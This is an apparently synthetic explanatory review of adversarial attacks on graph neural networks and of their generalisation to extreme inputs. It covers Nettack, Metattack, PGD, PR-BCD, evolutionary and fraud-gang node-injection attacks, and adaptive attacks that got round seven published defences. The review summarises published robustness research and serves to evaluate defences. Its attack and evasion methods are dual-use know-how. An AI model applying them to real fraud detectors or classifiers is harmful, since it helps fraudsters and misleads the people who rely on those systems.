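# Robustness of graph neural networks to perturbed inputs, and tests of their generalisation to extremes

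## Graph neural networks, perturbed inputs and extreme inputs

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that makes predictions from a graph, which is a set of objects (nodes) and the links between them (edges). In a citation network, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, surveys twelve fields that use these models, from drug discovery to fraud detection, and treats GNNs as the default choice for any data with links.

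A small change to a graph, whether malicious or accidental, may change the prediction of a graph neural network (GNN). A GNN that does well on familiar inputs may also fail on one that is larger, stranger or more extreme than anything in its training data. Both problems stem from the way a GNN mixes information between neighbouring nodes.

### Message passing

A computer can store a graph as two tables. The adjacency matrix has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix has one row per node, containing the numbers that describe it. Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers, is used throughout this literature, and its feature matrix shows which words each paper uses. If edges have no direction, the adjacency matrix is symmetric and adding an edge changes two entries, though researchers count it as one change.

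*Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017) showed that at least eight earlier models followed a single scheme, which it called message passing. For each node, a layer forms a message from every neighbour, typically by multiplying the neighbour's current vector by a learned matrix. It then combines the messages into one vector, a step called aggregation. Finally, it merges that vector with the node's own and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the node's new vector, which the next layer takes as input. After *k* layers, a node's vector depends on everything within *k* links of it.

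The numbering of the nodes is arbitrary, so the aggregation step has to ignore the order of the neighbours. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) describes the most widely used design, the graph convolutional network (GCN), in a simplified form that takes a mean over the neighbours and the node itself. Other models take a sum or a maximum. *Principal Neighbourhood Aggregation for Graph Nets* (Corso, Cavalleri and colleagues, 2020) combines the mean, maximum, minimum and standard deviation in one layer. Minimum aggregation matters later because shortest-path algorithms also take a minimum.

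Attention is a weighted mean with learned weights. The layer computes a score for each neighbour from the two nodes' vectors, exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, so the weights add up to one. An unusual neighbour can therefore count for either less or more than the others.

Taking the mean of the neighbours' features preserves their proportions but loses the number of neighbours, while taking the maximum loses repetitions. Xu and colleagues tested the effect on two collections of Reddit discussion graphs in which every node carried the same feature, so that only the connections distinguished one graph from another. A network with sum aggregation reached 92.4 per cent accuracy on the two-class collection and 57.5 per cent on the five-class one. With mean aggregation, accuracy was 50 and 20 per cent, no better than guessing, because the average of identical features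 is the same however many neighbours a node has.

The tasks in the following sections differ mainly in what happens after the last layer. Node classification predicts a label for each node, such as the topic of a paper, from a graph in which only some nodes have known labels. Graph-level prediction first pools all the node vectors into one, a step called the readout, and then predicts a property of the whole graph. Gilmer and colleagues did this for 13 properties of about 130,000 small organic molecules. Forecasting on a mesh treats points spread over the globe as nodes, with atmospheric measurements as features, and predicts the features at the next time step. Each forecast can be fed back in as input to predict several days ahead, but errors compound. GraphCast, a weather model covered later, forecasts this way.

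### What one added edge does

Take a node with n neighbours and suppose that the node and all its neighbours carry the score +1. A positive score means class A and a negative score class B. The layer takes the plain mean over the node and its neighbours, with no learned weights, so the result is 1. Now add edges to k further nodes that each carry −1. The mean runs over n + 1 + k scores, of which n + 1 are positive, and comes to

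(n + 1 − k) / (n + 1 + k).

A single added edge lowers the score from 1 to 0.5 when n = 2, but only to about 0.96 when n = 50. The predicted class flips once the number of added edges, k, exceeds n + 1, which takes four edges when n = 2 and 52 when n = 50.

Deleting edges lowers the score less than adding them here. If the attacker can make two changes at n = 2, two additions lower the score to 0.2, while one deletion and one addition leave it at 0.33. Two additions also give the lower score for every larger n.

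The other aggregations respond quite differently to the same added neighbour.

| Aggregation | n = 2, before and after | n = 50, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 → 0.5 | 1 → 0.96 |
| Sum | 3 → 2 | 51 → 50 |
| Minimum | 1 → −1 | 1 → −1 |
| Maximum | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Attention, newcomer weighted ten times as heavily as each other node | 1 → −0.54 | 1 → 0.67 |
| Attention, newcomer weighted a tenth as heavily | 1 → 0.94 | 1 → 0.996 |

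Under minimum aggregation, adding one neighbour with a score of −1 flips the class of a node whose existing neighbours all score +1, however many there are. Maximum aggregation withstands this attack but is vulnerable to the reverse. If the existing neighbours all score −1, one new +1 neighbour flips the maximum, while no number of them changes the minimum. Attention can be more or less robust than the mean, depending on weights that the model computes partly from the new neighbour's own features.

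Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, likewise treat added edges as extra data points in an average. They borrow the breakdown point from statistics, which is the smallest fraction of the data that an adversary must control to push an estimate arbitrarily far. For a mean, one data point is enough if its value can be arbitrarily large. An edge attack is more limited because it can only attach existing nodes with the features they already have, just as scores in the example can go no lower than −1. Even so, in one neighbourhood they plotted, adversarial neighbours making up about a quarter of the total moved the aggregate outside the region spanned by the clean ones.

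Real networks differ from the example in important ways. The full GCN formula divides each neighbour's contribution by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees (a node's degree is its number of edges), after adding one to each degree for the node's link to itself. A newcomer whose only edge is the new one therefore counts five times as much as a hub with 49 edges. Learned matrices also determine which features push towards which class, and with two layers the newcomer's own neighbours contribute too. Even so, the retests described later confirm that the dependence on n holds in practice.

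### The vocabulary of attacks

An evasion attack changes the graph used for prediction after the model has been trained on a clean one, whereas a poisoning attack changes the graph before training, so the model learns from corrupted data. The distinction is harder to draw in citation networks, where the nodes to be classified are usually in the graph during training with their labels hidden. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, argue that retraining the model on the altered graph is the more realistic test in that setting. They also distinguish direct attacks, which alter the target node itself, from influencer attacks, which alter only other nodes and affect the target through message passing.

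The budget is the largest number of changes an attack may make, where each added or deleted edge and each altered feature entry counts as one change. Budgets are hard to compare across papers. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) allows one to five changes per target node. Zügner and colleagues allow the target's degree plus two, because high-degree nodes are harder to attack. In the example above, this budget, n + 2, happens to be the number of added neighbours that turns the mean negative. Other attacks have one budget for the whole graph, often a percentage of its edges.

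Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes, so even an attacker limited to altering five of them has roughly 5 × 10³⁰ options. Random trials will almost never find the worst one, so attacks use optimisation to search for it.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. Ngo and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who has the model's parameters and the labels, and a black-box attacker as one who has neither. A gray-box attacker has the training data and labels but not the model, and so trains a substitute model and attacks that instead. White-box access is rare outside a laboratory. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, study it anyway, arguing that it reveals how a model behaves under "worst-case noise" and gives defences their hardest test. Bahi cautions that a real adversary may not be free to rewrite arbitrary edges, in which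 case the worst case overstates the danger. Both points hold, and which matters more depends on the application. For example, someone running fake accounts can create links fairly freely, but adding an edge to a molecule's graph in a file does not change the molecule itself.

The classification margin measures how far a prediction is from being wrong. It is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. If a model gives a paper probabilities of 0.6 for its true topic and 0.3 and 0.1 for two others, the margin is 0.3. A negative margin means the model has misclassified the node. Nodes with equal margins can take different numbers of edge changes to flip. In the earlier example of nodes with 2 and with 50 neighbours, both start at a score of 1 and so have equal margins, but one needs four added edges and the other needs 52. To make one of their proofs tractable,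 Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues assume that the budget needed to flip a node depends only on its margin, but they note that actual attacks still take other influences, such as degree, into account.

### What "extreme" can mean

An input can be extreme because its graph is larger than any in the training set. A GNN can still process the graph, since it applies the same learned weights at every node, but its internal values may fall outside the range they had in training. For example, if every node carries a score of 1 and no training node had more than ten neighbours, a sum over neighbours never exceeded 10 during training. At a node with a thousand neighbours, the sum is 1,000, which the rest of the network was not trained to process. A mean over neighbours would still be 1, but it does not help with tasks that depend on the number of neighbours.

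A graph of ordinary size can also have an unfamiliar structure. A new molecule may contain a ring system absent from the training data, or a power grid may connect its stations in a new pattern. Bahi lists shifts in structure, size, node features and label balance among the recurring reasons why graph models fail outside their training distribution.

The value to be predicted can also be extreme, even when the input looks ordinary. A molecule built from common fragments may have a property in the tail of the distribution, where values are rare. Such a property is hard to predict because the model must output a value larger or smaller than nearly every value in its training data.

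A temperature can break a local record and still be common elsewhere. For example, 40 °C would far exceed Edinburgh's record but is ordinary on a summer afternoon in Baghdad. A mesh-based model shares its weights across all nodes, so it has processed such temperatures many times in training, though over other terrain and at other latitudes, and it may be able to apply what it learned there to Edinburgh. It has no such examples for a temperature higher than any in the training archive, at any location. Calling both events "unprecedented" hides this difference, and a good result on a local record is weak evidence that the model can handle a global one.

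A GNN that succeeds in one of these senses may not succeed in the others. For example, a weather model that uses the same mesh for every forecast is never run on a larger graph or a new pattern of edges, so evidence that GNNs cope with growing graphs is not direct evidence of how well the model would forecast heatwaves.

### Why test accuracy measures neither property

A graph neural network is robust if its prediction stays the same when small changes to the input graph leave the correct answer unchanged. Extrapolation requires accurate predictions for inputs far from the training data, where the correct answer may also be far from any in that data.

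A model can be robust to perturbed inputs without generalising to extreme ones, and vice versa. A model that gives the same output for every input is perfectly robust but extrapolates very badly. A network that has learned the exact shortest-path rule would give correct distances on a graph of any size, yet adding one edge could change its answer from 50 steps to 1. That change would be correct, so a large response to a small perturbation is not always a defect.

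Ordinary test accuracy is an average over unaltered cases, usually from the same distribution as the training data, so it does not measure how sensitive a model is to perturbations. On a version of Cora, Zügner and colleagues found that a GCN classified 90 per cent of their chosen target nodes correctly on the clean graph, but only 1 per cent after direct attacks.

A random split also tends to put examples similar to the training examples into the test set. According to Bahi, molecular models do worse on molecules whose cores, known as scaffolds, are absent from the training set than they do on random splits.

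When a test set does include extreme cases, the average score hides how well a model handles them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 cases are extreme. A model that gets all ten wrong and everything else right scores 99 per cent, which is higher than the score of a model that gets all ten right and 97 per cent of the rest. Scoring the ten separately would reverse the ranking, but that score would be very noisy, because each case would change it by ten percentage points.

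## Attacks that change edges and node features

An attacker who wants a GNN to make mistakes has to pick, out of all the graphs within the budget, the one on which the model does worst. For an evasion attack, with the model's weights θ fixed, the problem is to find

max L_attack(f_θ(G′)) over all graphs G′ within the budget,

where f_θ(G′) stands for the model's predictions on the altered graph and L_attack is a number that rises as those predictions get worse. For a poisoning attack, the weights depend on the altered graph as well:

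max L_attack(f_θ*(G′)), where θ* minimises L_train(f_θ(G′)).

Poisoning is the harder problem, because testing a single candidate graph properly means training a new model on it.

Attacks on image classifiers usually follow the gradient. They compute how the loss responds to a tiny change in each pixel, then shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. An edge is either present or absent, so it cannot be shifted slightly. The gradient can still be computed, but it describes the effect of adding a small fraction of an edge. If a −1 node is attached by a link of weight *a* to the earlier node with two neighbours and a score of 1, the mean becomes (3 − *a*)/(3 + *a*), whose slope at *a* = 0 is −2/3. Extrapolating from that slope gives a score of 0.33 after one added edge and −0.33 after two, which would flip the class. The true scores are 0.5 and 0.2, and the flip takes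 four edges.

Zügner and colleagues plotted trained networks' gradients against the true change in loss and found that the two sometimes had opposite signs, which can mislead an attacker. In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) found pairs of edges that each lowered the loss when flipped alone but raised it when flipped together.

### Nettack

The 2018 attack by Zügner and colleagues, which they named Nettack, targets one node at a time and avoids the gradient problem by working on a simpler model. They took a two-layer GCN and removed the ReLU between the layers. The class scores then reduce to

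Â² X W,

where Â is the adjacency matrix with self-links, normalised by degree, X is the feature matrix and W is a single matrix of learned weights. The attacker trains this surrogate once, on the clean graph. The target's scores depend on only one row of Â², and the paper derives a formula that updates each entry of that row in constant time when an edge flips. Nettack can therefore compute exactly what each candidate edge does to the surrogate. Features are easier still: the scores are linear in X, so here the gradient is exact.

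The algorithm tries to raise the score of the highest-scoring wrong class as far as possible above that of the correct class. At each step it finds the most damaging edge flip and the most damaging feature flip, and makes the more damaging of the two. It repeats this until the budget runs out. It never reverses a change, so it can miss two edge flips that do damage only when made together.

Two further rules keep the altered graph inconspicuous. The first limits changes to the distribution of degrees, which in many real networks roughly follows a power law. Nettack fits power laws to the original and altered degrees, separately and pooled, and rejects any edge that pushes a likelihood-ratio statistic above about 0.004. This threshold is very strict, since two samples from the same power law would exceed it 95 per cent of the time. The second rule lets the attacker delete any word from a paper,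 but add one only if it often occurs alongside the words already there. Formally, one random step from the paper's own words, on a graph linking words that occur together, must reach the new word with at least half the highest possible probability. The algorithm added words like "bayesian" and "inference" to papers on neural networks under this rule, but added "david" without it.

The experiments used two citation networks, Cora-ML and Citeseer, and PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs. For each of five data splits, the researchers chose 40 target nodes that the surrogate classified correctly: the ten with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest and 20 at random. They limited the number of changes for each target to its degree plus two, and retrained the GCN on each altered graph.

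| Attack | Cora-ML, targets still correct (%) | Citeseer (%) | PolBlogs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 88 | 93 |
| Random links to nodes of other classes | 61 | 60 | 36 |
| Gradient sign method | 3 | 7 | 41 |
| Nettack through five neighbours only | 67 | 62 | 86 |
| Nettack on the target itself | 1 | 2 | 6 |

In the random row, links chosen without optimisation lower the GCN's score by 29 points on Cora-ML, so part of the damage comes from the generous budget. The attack can make five changes to a paper with three links, enough to replace its whole neighbourhood. A later section covers whether such a paper still belongs to its old class. The choice of targets may also make the attack look stronger than it is, since Ngo and colleagues argue that it under-represents high-degree nodes. The next section covers their retest.

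Nettack could still do significant damage with access to only the tenth of Cora-ML nearest the target, although attacks through neighbours needed about three-quarters of the graph. The changes also affected models other than the surrogate, but to varying degrees. On PolBlogs, the column network, a different message-passing model, still classified 47 per cent of the targets correctly after a direct attack.

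### Poisoning through the training process

Nettack's search does not account for retraining, so the damage may not survive it. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) includes training in the search, and aims to lower accuracy over the whole graph instead of at one node. Its attack, Metattack, treats the adjacency matrix as a setting of the training run, like a learning rate. It trains a surrogate for 100 steps of gradient descent, then differentiates the final loss back through all of them with respect to each entry of the matrix. The resulting meta-gradient estimates how changing each edge would affect the model after training. The algorithm flips the edge with the highest score, retrains from fresh random weights, and repeats until it reaches its budget. Since the attacker does not know the test labels, the best version uses the surrogate's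 predictions in their place.

A poisoning attack that changed 5 per cent of edges raised a GCN's error rate from 16.6 to 24.5 per cent on Cora-ML, from 28.5 to 34.6 per cent on Citeseer and from 6.4 to 22.5 per cent on PolBlogs. A baseline that used every true label to randomly delete links within classes and add links between them raised the error rates to only 18.0, 28.9 and 11.2 per cent respectively. On Citeseer, the poisoned GCN did worse than a classifier that ignores the edges.

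Zügner and Günnemann poisoned Cora-ML by changing a quarter of its edges. Weights trained on the clean graph reached 85 per cent accuracy on that graph and 83 per cent on the poisoned one, but weights trained on the poisoned graph reached only 52 per cent on the clean one. The altered edges therefore did their harm mainly during training and would barely affect a model trained before the attack, so results for poisoning and evasion are not interchangeable, even at the same budget.

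About 80 per cent of Metattack's changes added edges, mostly between nodes of different classes, which fits the arithmetic of averages in the previous section. But the label-aware baseline also joined nodes of different classes and did far less damage. The paper leaves open why Metattack's edges were so destructive.

### Relaxed edges and random blocks

Metattack still flips one edge at a time. In *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) optimised all the candidate flips together. They gave every pair of nodes a number between 0 and 1, treated as the probability of flipping the edge between them, and adjusted these numbers by gradient descent. If a step takes the total over the budget, a projection subtracts the same amount from every number, then sets negative results to 0 and results above 1 to 1. The amount is chosen so that the new total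 equals the budget. For example, with a budget of one edge and three candidates at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, subtracting 0.35 leaves 0.55, 0.45 and 0. Finally, the attacker uses these probabilities to draw 20 random sets of edges to flip and keeps the most damaging set that fits the budget.

This method, projected gradient descent (PGD), raised a fixed GCN's error on Cora from 18.2 to 28.0 per cent with 5 per cent of edges changed. In the same test, Metattack raised it to only 22.7 per cent, as expected for an attack that targets training. When the model could retrain, the error was 30.8 per cent under a variant of PGD and 29.6 per cent under Metattack. On Citeseer, the two attacks produced nearly equal error rates.

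PGD stores a number for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. It takes around 20 gigabytes on PubMed, a citation network of 19,717 papers. For Products, a network of 2.4 million nodes, the full adjacency matrix alone would take 24 terabytes, whereas a list of the existing edges takes 2.5 gigabytes. Geisler and colleagues reduced the memory needed with projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which runs PGD on a random block of perhaps a few million node pairs. The attack replaces pairs whose probability falls to zero with new random pairs. If more than half the block is still in use, it also replaces the weakest entries. After a set number of rounds, it stops drawing new pairs and fine-tunes those that remain. Its memory use therefore depends on the size of the block. On Cora-ML, with a budget of 10 per cent of edges, PR-BCD cut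 a GCN's accuracy from 82.7 to 64.5 per cent and full PGD cut it to 66.2, so using random blocks did not weaken the attack there. On Products, changing about 2 per cent of edges pushed accuracy below 60 per cent, roughly what a network that ignores edges achieves.

In the same paper, Geisler and colleagues also found a flaw in the loss used by most earlier attacks. These attacks maximised cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. This loss keeps growing as that probability approaches zero, so an attack can increase it by targeting nodes that are already misclassified, which does not reduce accuracy. Geisler and colleagues replaced it with the hyperbolic tangent of the margin between the best wrong class and the true one, which levels off once a node is clearly misclassified. For a greedy attack on PubMed, another loss that counts only correctly classified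 nodes doubled the fall in accuracy. Some of the robustness in older results was therefore due to attacks wasting their budget on nodes that were already misclassified.

Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann (2023), in *Poisoning × Evasion*, then used PR-BCD both before and after training, with a combined budget of 5 per cent of edges. On PubMed, a GCN's accuracy fell from 78 per cent to 41 under evasion alone, 12 under poisoning alone and 3 under the combination. PubMed has three classes, so random guessing would do far better than 3 per cent. The setting was fragile, though, with 60 labelled papers in a network of nearly 20,000. Splitting the budget can also weaken the attack. On Cora, a model with attention kept 29 per cent accuracy under the combined attack but only 22 under evasion alone.

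### Evolutionary search

EvA (evolutionary attack), by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, uses a genetic algorithm instead of gradients. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate attacks, 1,024 in the standard set-up, and combines the better ones to make new ones. Each candidate is a list of node pairs to flip, no longer than the budget. The algorithm runs the model on each altered graph and ranks the lists by the accuracy that remains. It chooses each parent by drawing two lists at random and taking the better one. It then splices two parents together at 30 random points and replaces roughly one entry in a hundred with a new pair. The cycle repeats for 500 rounds, and the best lists survive from one round to the next.

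Each randomly chosen replacement pair must include an attacked node that the model still classifies correctly, because more changes around a misclassified node would gain nothing. The algorithm stores only the flips, so its memory use grows in proportion to the budget for a given population size. For large graphs, it splits the attacked nodes into groups and handles them one group at a time.

EvA can also optimise accuracy directly. Earlier attacks needed a smooth substitute because accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. The choice of objective mattered more than the breeding rules. In one comparison on CoraML at a 10 per cent budget, a basic genetic search using cross-entropy left accuracy at 76.9 per cent. Better replacement rules reduced it to 68.8, switching the objective to accuracy reduced it to 48.3, and both together reduced it to 42.0. The objective cannot fully explain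 EvA's advantage, however, because PR-BCD still lagged well behind with its improved loss. The authors suspect that PR-BCD gets stuck in local optima.

The main experiments are evasion attacks on test nodes that were absent during training. The budget is a share of the edges that touch the attacked nodes. For a GCN on CoraML, with a clean accuracy of 81.1 per cent, the results were:

| Budget | Accuracy after PR-BCD (%) | Accuracy after EvA (%) | Difference (points) |
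|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76.4 | 74.8 | 1.6 |
| 2% | 73.2 | 69.0 | 4.2 |
| 5% | 66.5 | 53.0 | 13.5 |
| 10% | 58.5 | 42.0 | 16.5 |
| 15% | 52.7 | 37.7 | 15.0 |
| 20% | 47.2 | 35.4 | 11.8 |

Akhondzadeh and colleagues report an average additional drop of about 11 per cent across their experiments. They almost certainly mean percentage points, because the differences in this table average 10.5 points, while the relative reductions average 18 per cent.

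EvA's advantage does not hold in every setting. When the test nodes were already in the graph during training, EvA and two rival attacks on the same kind of model came within about two points of one another at budgets of 15 and 20 per cent. On arXiv, a citation network of about 169,000 papers, PR-BCD did slightly better at a 1 per cent budget until EvA attacked the nodes in groups, which also helps PR-BCD. Against single nodes, PR-BCD did better when only one edge could be changed. With up to ten edges, EvA was clearly stronger: it failed on 2 of the CoraML targets, while PR-BCD failed on 16. This pattern makes sense if gradient-based attacks are weaker because of how edges interact.

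EvA also needs more computation. With a population of 1,024 over 500 rounds, it evaluates the model about half a million times. EvA and PR-BCD performed comparably on PubMed with less than a minute of computing, but EvA kept improving with more time and memory, while PR-BCD hardly did.

### What a stronger attack does to older figures

If an attack brings accuracy down to 58.5 per cent, the worst case is 58.5 per cent or lower, but the attack doesn't show how much lower. Geisler and colleagues acknowledged this limitation of their own method. At a 10 per cent budget, the PR-BCD column above overestimates the robustness of a GCN by at least 16.5 points, and the EvA column may overestimate it too. A lower bound on worst-case accuracy requires certificates, which are covered in their own section and which EvA can also attack.

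Comparisons between models may be more reliable than the absolute figures. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also tested a GCN trained on graphs altered by PR-BCD. At a 10 per cent budget, this training raised accuracy by 5.6 points under PR-BCD and 7.1 points under EvA. The defended model's accuracy under EvA was still 49.1 per cent, lower than the undefended model's under PR-BCD.

### Edges against features

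Changing an edge does more damage than changing a feature. On Nettack's surrogate, edge flips moved the loss further than word flips, though combining the two worked best and needed only around three changes to misclassify a typical target. Edge flips have more effect because of how the surrogate computes its scores. Flipping one of a paper's words changes the scores by that word's weight, scaled by how strongly the paper influences the target, while a new edge brings in all the words of another paper in the graph and some from that paper's neighbours.

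With 10 per cent perturbations on Citeseer, Metattack raised the GCN's error to 38.6 per cent by changing edges alone, but only to 37.2 per cent when it could also change words in the node features. An ideal attacker would do at least as well with more options, so the gap, if it is more than noise, reflects the greedy search. Zügner and Günnemann attributed the gap to the perturbation limit, which counts a changed word the same as a changed edge.

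Counting each changed matrix entry equally is hard to defend outside a benchmark. The owner of a profile or an abstract can rewrite it in a few minutes and change dozens of features, whereas adding a link may need someone else's consent. Edge attacks are stronger per entry changed, but that is weak evidence of which attack is easier for a person to carry out. Feature attacks probably deserve more study than they have had.

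### What a real adversary could change

Bahi cautioned that few real adversaries can change edges at will. For example, a social network user can follow other accounts but cannot end a friendship between two strangers. Similarly, an author can cite any work in a new paper but cannot remove a citation from someone else's.

Attackers can add new nodes more easily than they can alter existing ones. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), a review, describes a poisoning attack that adds unconnected fake nodes, then uses reinforcement learning to choose their links and labels one by one. In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, Choi, Kim and Whang (2024) applied node injection to fraud detection, arguing that altering existing links takes privileged access. They modelled gangs that post spam reviews under several identities, spread fake news through false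 accounts or obtain false diagnoses with the help of doctors. The gang already has fraudulent nodes in the graph and adds new ones to make the existing ones look honest. Their attack, MonTi, generates the features and links of all the new nodes together, within separate limits on nodes and edges. It outperformed earlier injection attacks on five real graphs.

This attacker is much more believable. The gang in Choi and colleagues' experiments cannot see inside the detector, but it knows the whole graph and some of the labels, and trains a surrogate model on them. Having that much information seems plausible for product reviews, where much of the data is public, but for medical insurance claims the gang would probably need an insider.

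Attackers can also use hijacked or purchased accounts. Nettack's attacks through five neighbours roughly correspond to this case, and they did far less harm than direct attacks. Even random links attached directly to the target did more harm. Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested a larger version on arXiv, with 1,000 randomly chosen nodes representing purchased accounts and 1,500 others as targets. With a 1 per cent budget, EvA left accuracy at 59.3 per cent and PR-BCD left it at 64.9 per cent, but with a 5 per cent budget the two accuracies were less than a percentage point apart.

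Staying unnoticed also weakens the attack. Nettack's degree test covers the whole network, so a single node could gain many links without failing it. A stricter rule forbids any node to gain more than half its original number of links. Under that rule, EvA reduced a GCN's accuracy on CoraML to 56.1 per cent at a 10 per cent budget, compared with 42.0 per cent without it. Few operators of a fraud detector would answer half a million trial queries from a stranger, so an outsider would have to run EvA on a surrogate model. EvA's results above come from searching on the attacked model itself.

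## What happened when defences and attacks were retested

Researchers have proposed dozens of defences against these attacks, and most looked effective in the papers that introduced them. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, surveyed 49 defences and found that almost none had been tested against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. The usual test was to attack an ordinary GCN and then run the defended model on the altered graph. This only shows whether a defence stops edges chosen to fool a different model.

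The same had already happened with image classifiers, where attacks tailored to each method defeated ten ways of detecting altered images and later seven of nine defences.

### Seven defences and how to get round them

Before running any experiments, Mujkanovic and colleagues chose seven defences to cover the main approaches, usually taking the most cited of each type. They left out adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacked graphs, partly because a poisoning attacker corrupts the graph that such training starts from.

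| Defence | What it does | How the adaptive attack got round it |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes edges between nodes with too few features in common | Added only edges that pass the filter |
| GNNGuard | Deletes edges between dissimilar nodes in every layer and weights the rest by similarity | Linked very similar nodes and deleted more genuine edges |
| SVD-GCN | Replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation | Linked nodes of very high degree |
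| ProGNN | Learns a cleaner graph during training | Optimised against several trained copies of the model |
| RGCN | Represents nodes as probability distributions and gives uncertain features less weight | Followed the defended model's own gradients |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Gives less weight to neighbours far from the neighbourhood's median | Extended the distance calculation to nodes that were not yet neighbours |
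| GRAND | Blanks out random nodes' features during training and rewards consistent predictions | Fixed the random seed and started from an attack on ProGNN |

The experiments used Citeseer and Cora ML, here a network of 2,485 papers and 5,069 citations. Attacks on the whole graph could change up to 15 per cent of its edges, and attacks on a single node could change up to twice as many edges as the node had. For each number of allowed changes, the researchers kept the most damaging result from several attacks. Many defences did badly with their original settings, so the researchers retuned them for robustness without sacrificing accuracy on unperturbed graphs. They tuned the undefended GCN in the same way.

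To compare models across attack budgets, they plotted accuracy against the size of a whole-graph attack and measured the area between that curve and the accuracy of a classifier that ignores edges. A model no more accurate than that classifier scores zero, because using the graph gives it no advantage. For attacks on single nodes, they used the whole area under the curve.

Adaptive attacks left these scores 40 per cent lower on average than attacks transferred from a GCN did. This is a relative fall, such as from 0.50 to 0.30, not a 40-point fall in accuracy. SVD-GCN did worst. Its accuracy on Cora ML fell to 24 per cent in one whole-graph test and 9 per cent in the other, with budgets of 2.5 per cent of edges for poisoning and 5 per cent for evasion. Random guessing among Cora ML's seven classes would be right about 14 per cent of the time.

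Almost half of the seven defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others did about as well. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, though it was smaller than their original papers reported, and GRAND's was clearer on Citeseer than on Cora ML. The defences may be weaker than these results suggest, because researchers have spent years refining attacks on GCNs and far less time attacking these defences.

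### Why an edge filter fails once the attacker knows its rule

Jaccard-GCN is based on the observation that attacks tend to link papers with little in common. For each edge, it divides the number of words the two papers share by the number of words that appear in either, and deletes the edge if the result is at or below a threshold. The retest used a threshold of zero, so an edge survived if the papers shared even one word. For example, two papers of 20 words each that share one word have a similarity of 1/39, or about 0.03, so the edge between them would be kept.

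In the earlier example, a node and its two neighbours all score +1 under a plain mean, so an attacker needs four new neighbours scoring −1 to flip the node's class. If the graph has 1,000 nodes scoring −1 and the filter blocks edges to 900 of them, the attacker can still flip the class using four of the other 100, because the filter doesn't reduce the damage done by each edge it allows.

A filter therefore helps against an informed attacker only if the edges it lets through are much less harmful than the ones it blocks. A transferred attack doesn't test this. If the attack picks its four edges without regard to the filter's rule, the filter may block all four, and the model looks perfectly robust even though four other edges would have flipped the prediction.

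Raising the threshold would block more harmful edges, but it would also delete genuine ones. Under the same plain mean, flipping a node with five neighbours takes seven added edges. If the filter deletes the edges to three of those neighbours, four added edges are enough. A strict filter can therefore make a node easier to flip than having no filter, which may be one reason some defended models did worse than the GCN.

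Adaptive attacks on Jaccard-GCN joined nodes of the same class about as often as attacks on the plain GCN did, so shared words were a poor way to tell which edges were harmful. The researchers had a working attack on Jaccard-GCN after about half an hour. They also tested a version of the filter for numerical features on the much larger arXiv citation network. It gave some protection against a transferred attack but did slightly worse than a GCN under an adaptive one.

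GNNGuard's filter is harder to evade because, in each layer, it compares the current vectors of connected nodes and removes the edge between them if their cosine similarity is below 0.1. The strongest attacks on it added edges between nodes with very similar features. They also deleted more edges than attacks on most other models, and a filter cannot restore deleted edges.

### Defences that look strong because attacking them is awkward

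An adjacency matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. SVD-GCN uses a low-rank approximation of the matrix, which keeps only the strongest few. Nettack mostly changes the weak patterns, so SVD-GCN removes much of the attack's effect. Gradient attacks also work poorly against SVD-GCN, because the patterns shift erratically when the matrix changes slightly, which makes the gradients nearly useless.

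Mujkanovic and colleagues got round this by estimating how much of each change would survive the approximation. If A is the original matrix, δA the attacker's changes and LRA the low-rank approximation, they used

LRA(A + δA) ≈ LRA(A) + δA ∘ W, with W_ij = (P_ii + P_jj)/2,

where ∘ multiplies matching entries and P is the projection onto the patterns that SVD-GCN keeps. P_ii is close to 1 if changes to node i's links mostly survive and close to 0 if they mostly vanish. An edge between nodes with values of 0.9 and 0.7 gets a weight of 0.8, while an edge between two nodes at 0.1 gets only 0.1. The highest values tend to belong to high-degree nodes, because these dominate the strongest patterns. The attack therefore linked hubs to each other, and the defence preserved those edges.

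This attack took about three days to develop. The paper that introduced SVD-GCN also included an adaptive attack, but it did much less damage, so even a test designed around a defence can miss its main weakness.

ProGNN adjusts the graph while it trains, keeping it close to the original but pushing it to be sparse and low-rank and to link similar nodes. It was difficult to attack for a different reason. The first attacks worked only if the victim trained from the same random starting point as the attacker's copy, and a tester who stopped there would have concluded that ProGNN was robust. Optimising the changes to the graph against several copies, one chosen at random at each step, largely solved this problem.

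Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a quick first test for new defences. The test can show that a defence is weak, but passing it does not prove that a defence is strong. For example, SVD-GCN would partly pass if the collection left out the graphs made to attack it.

### Retesting the attacks

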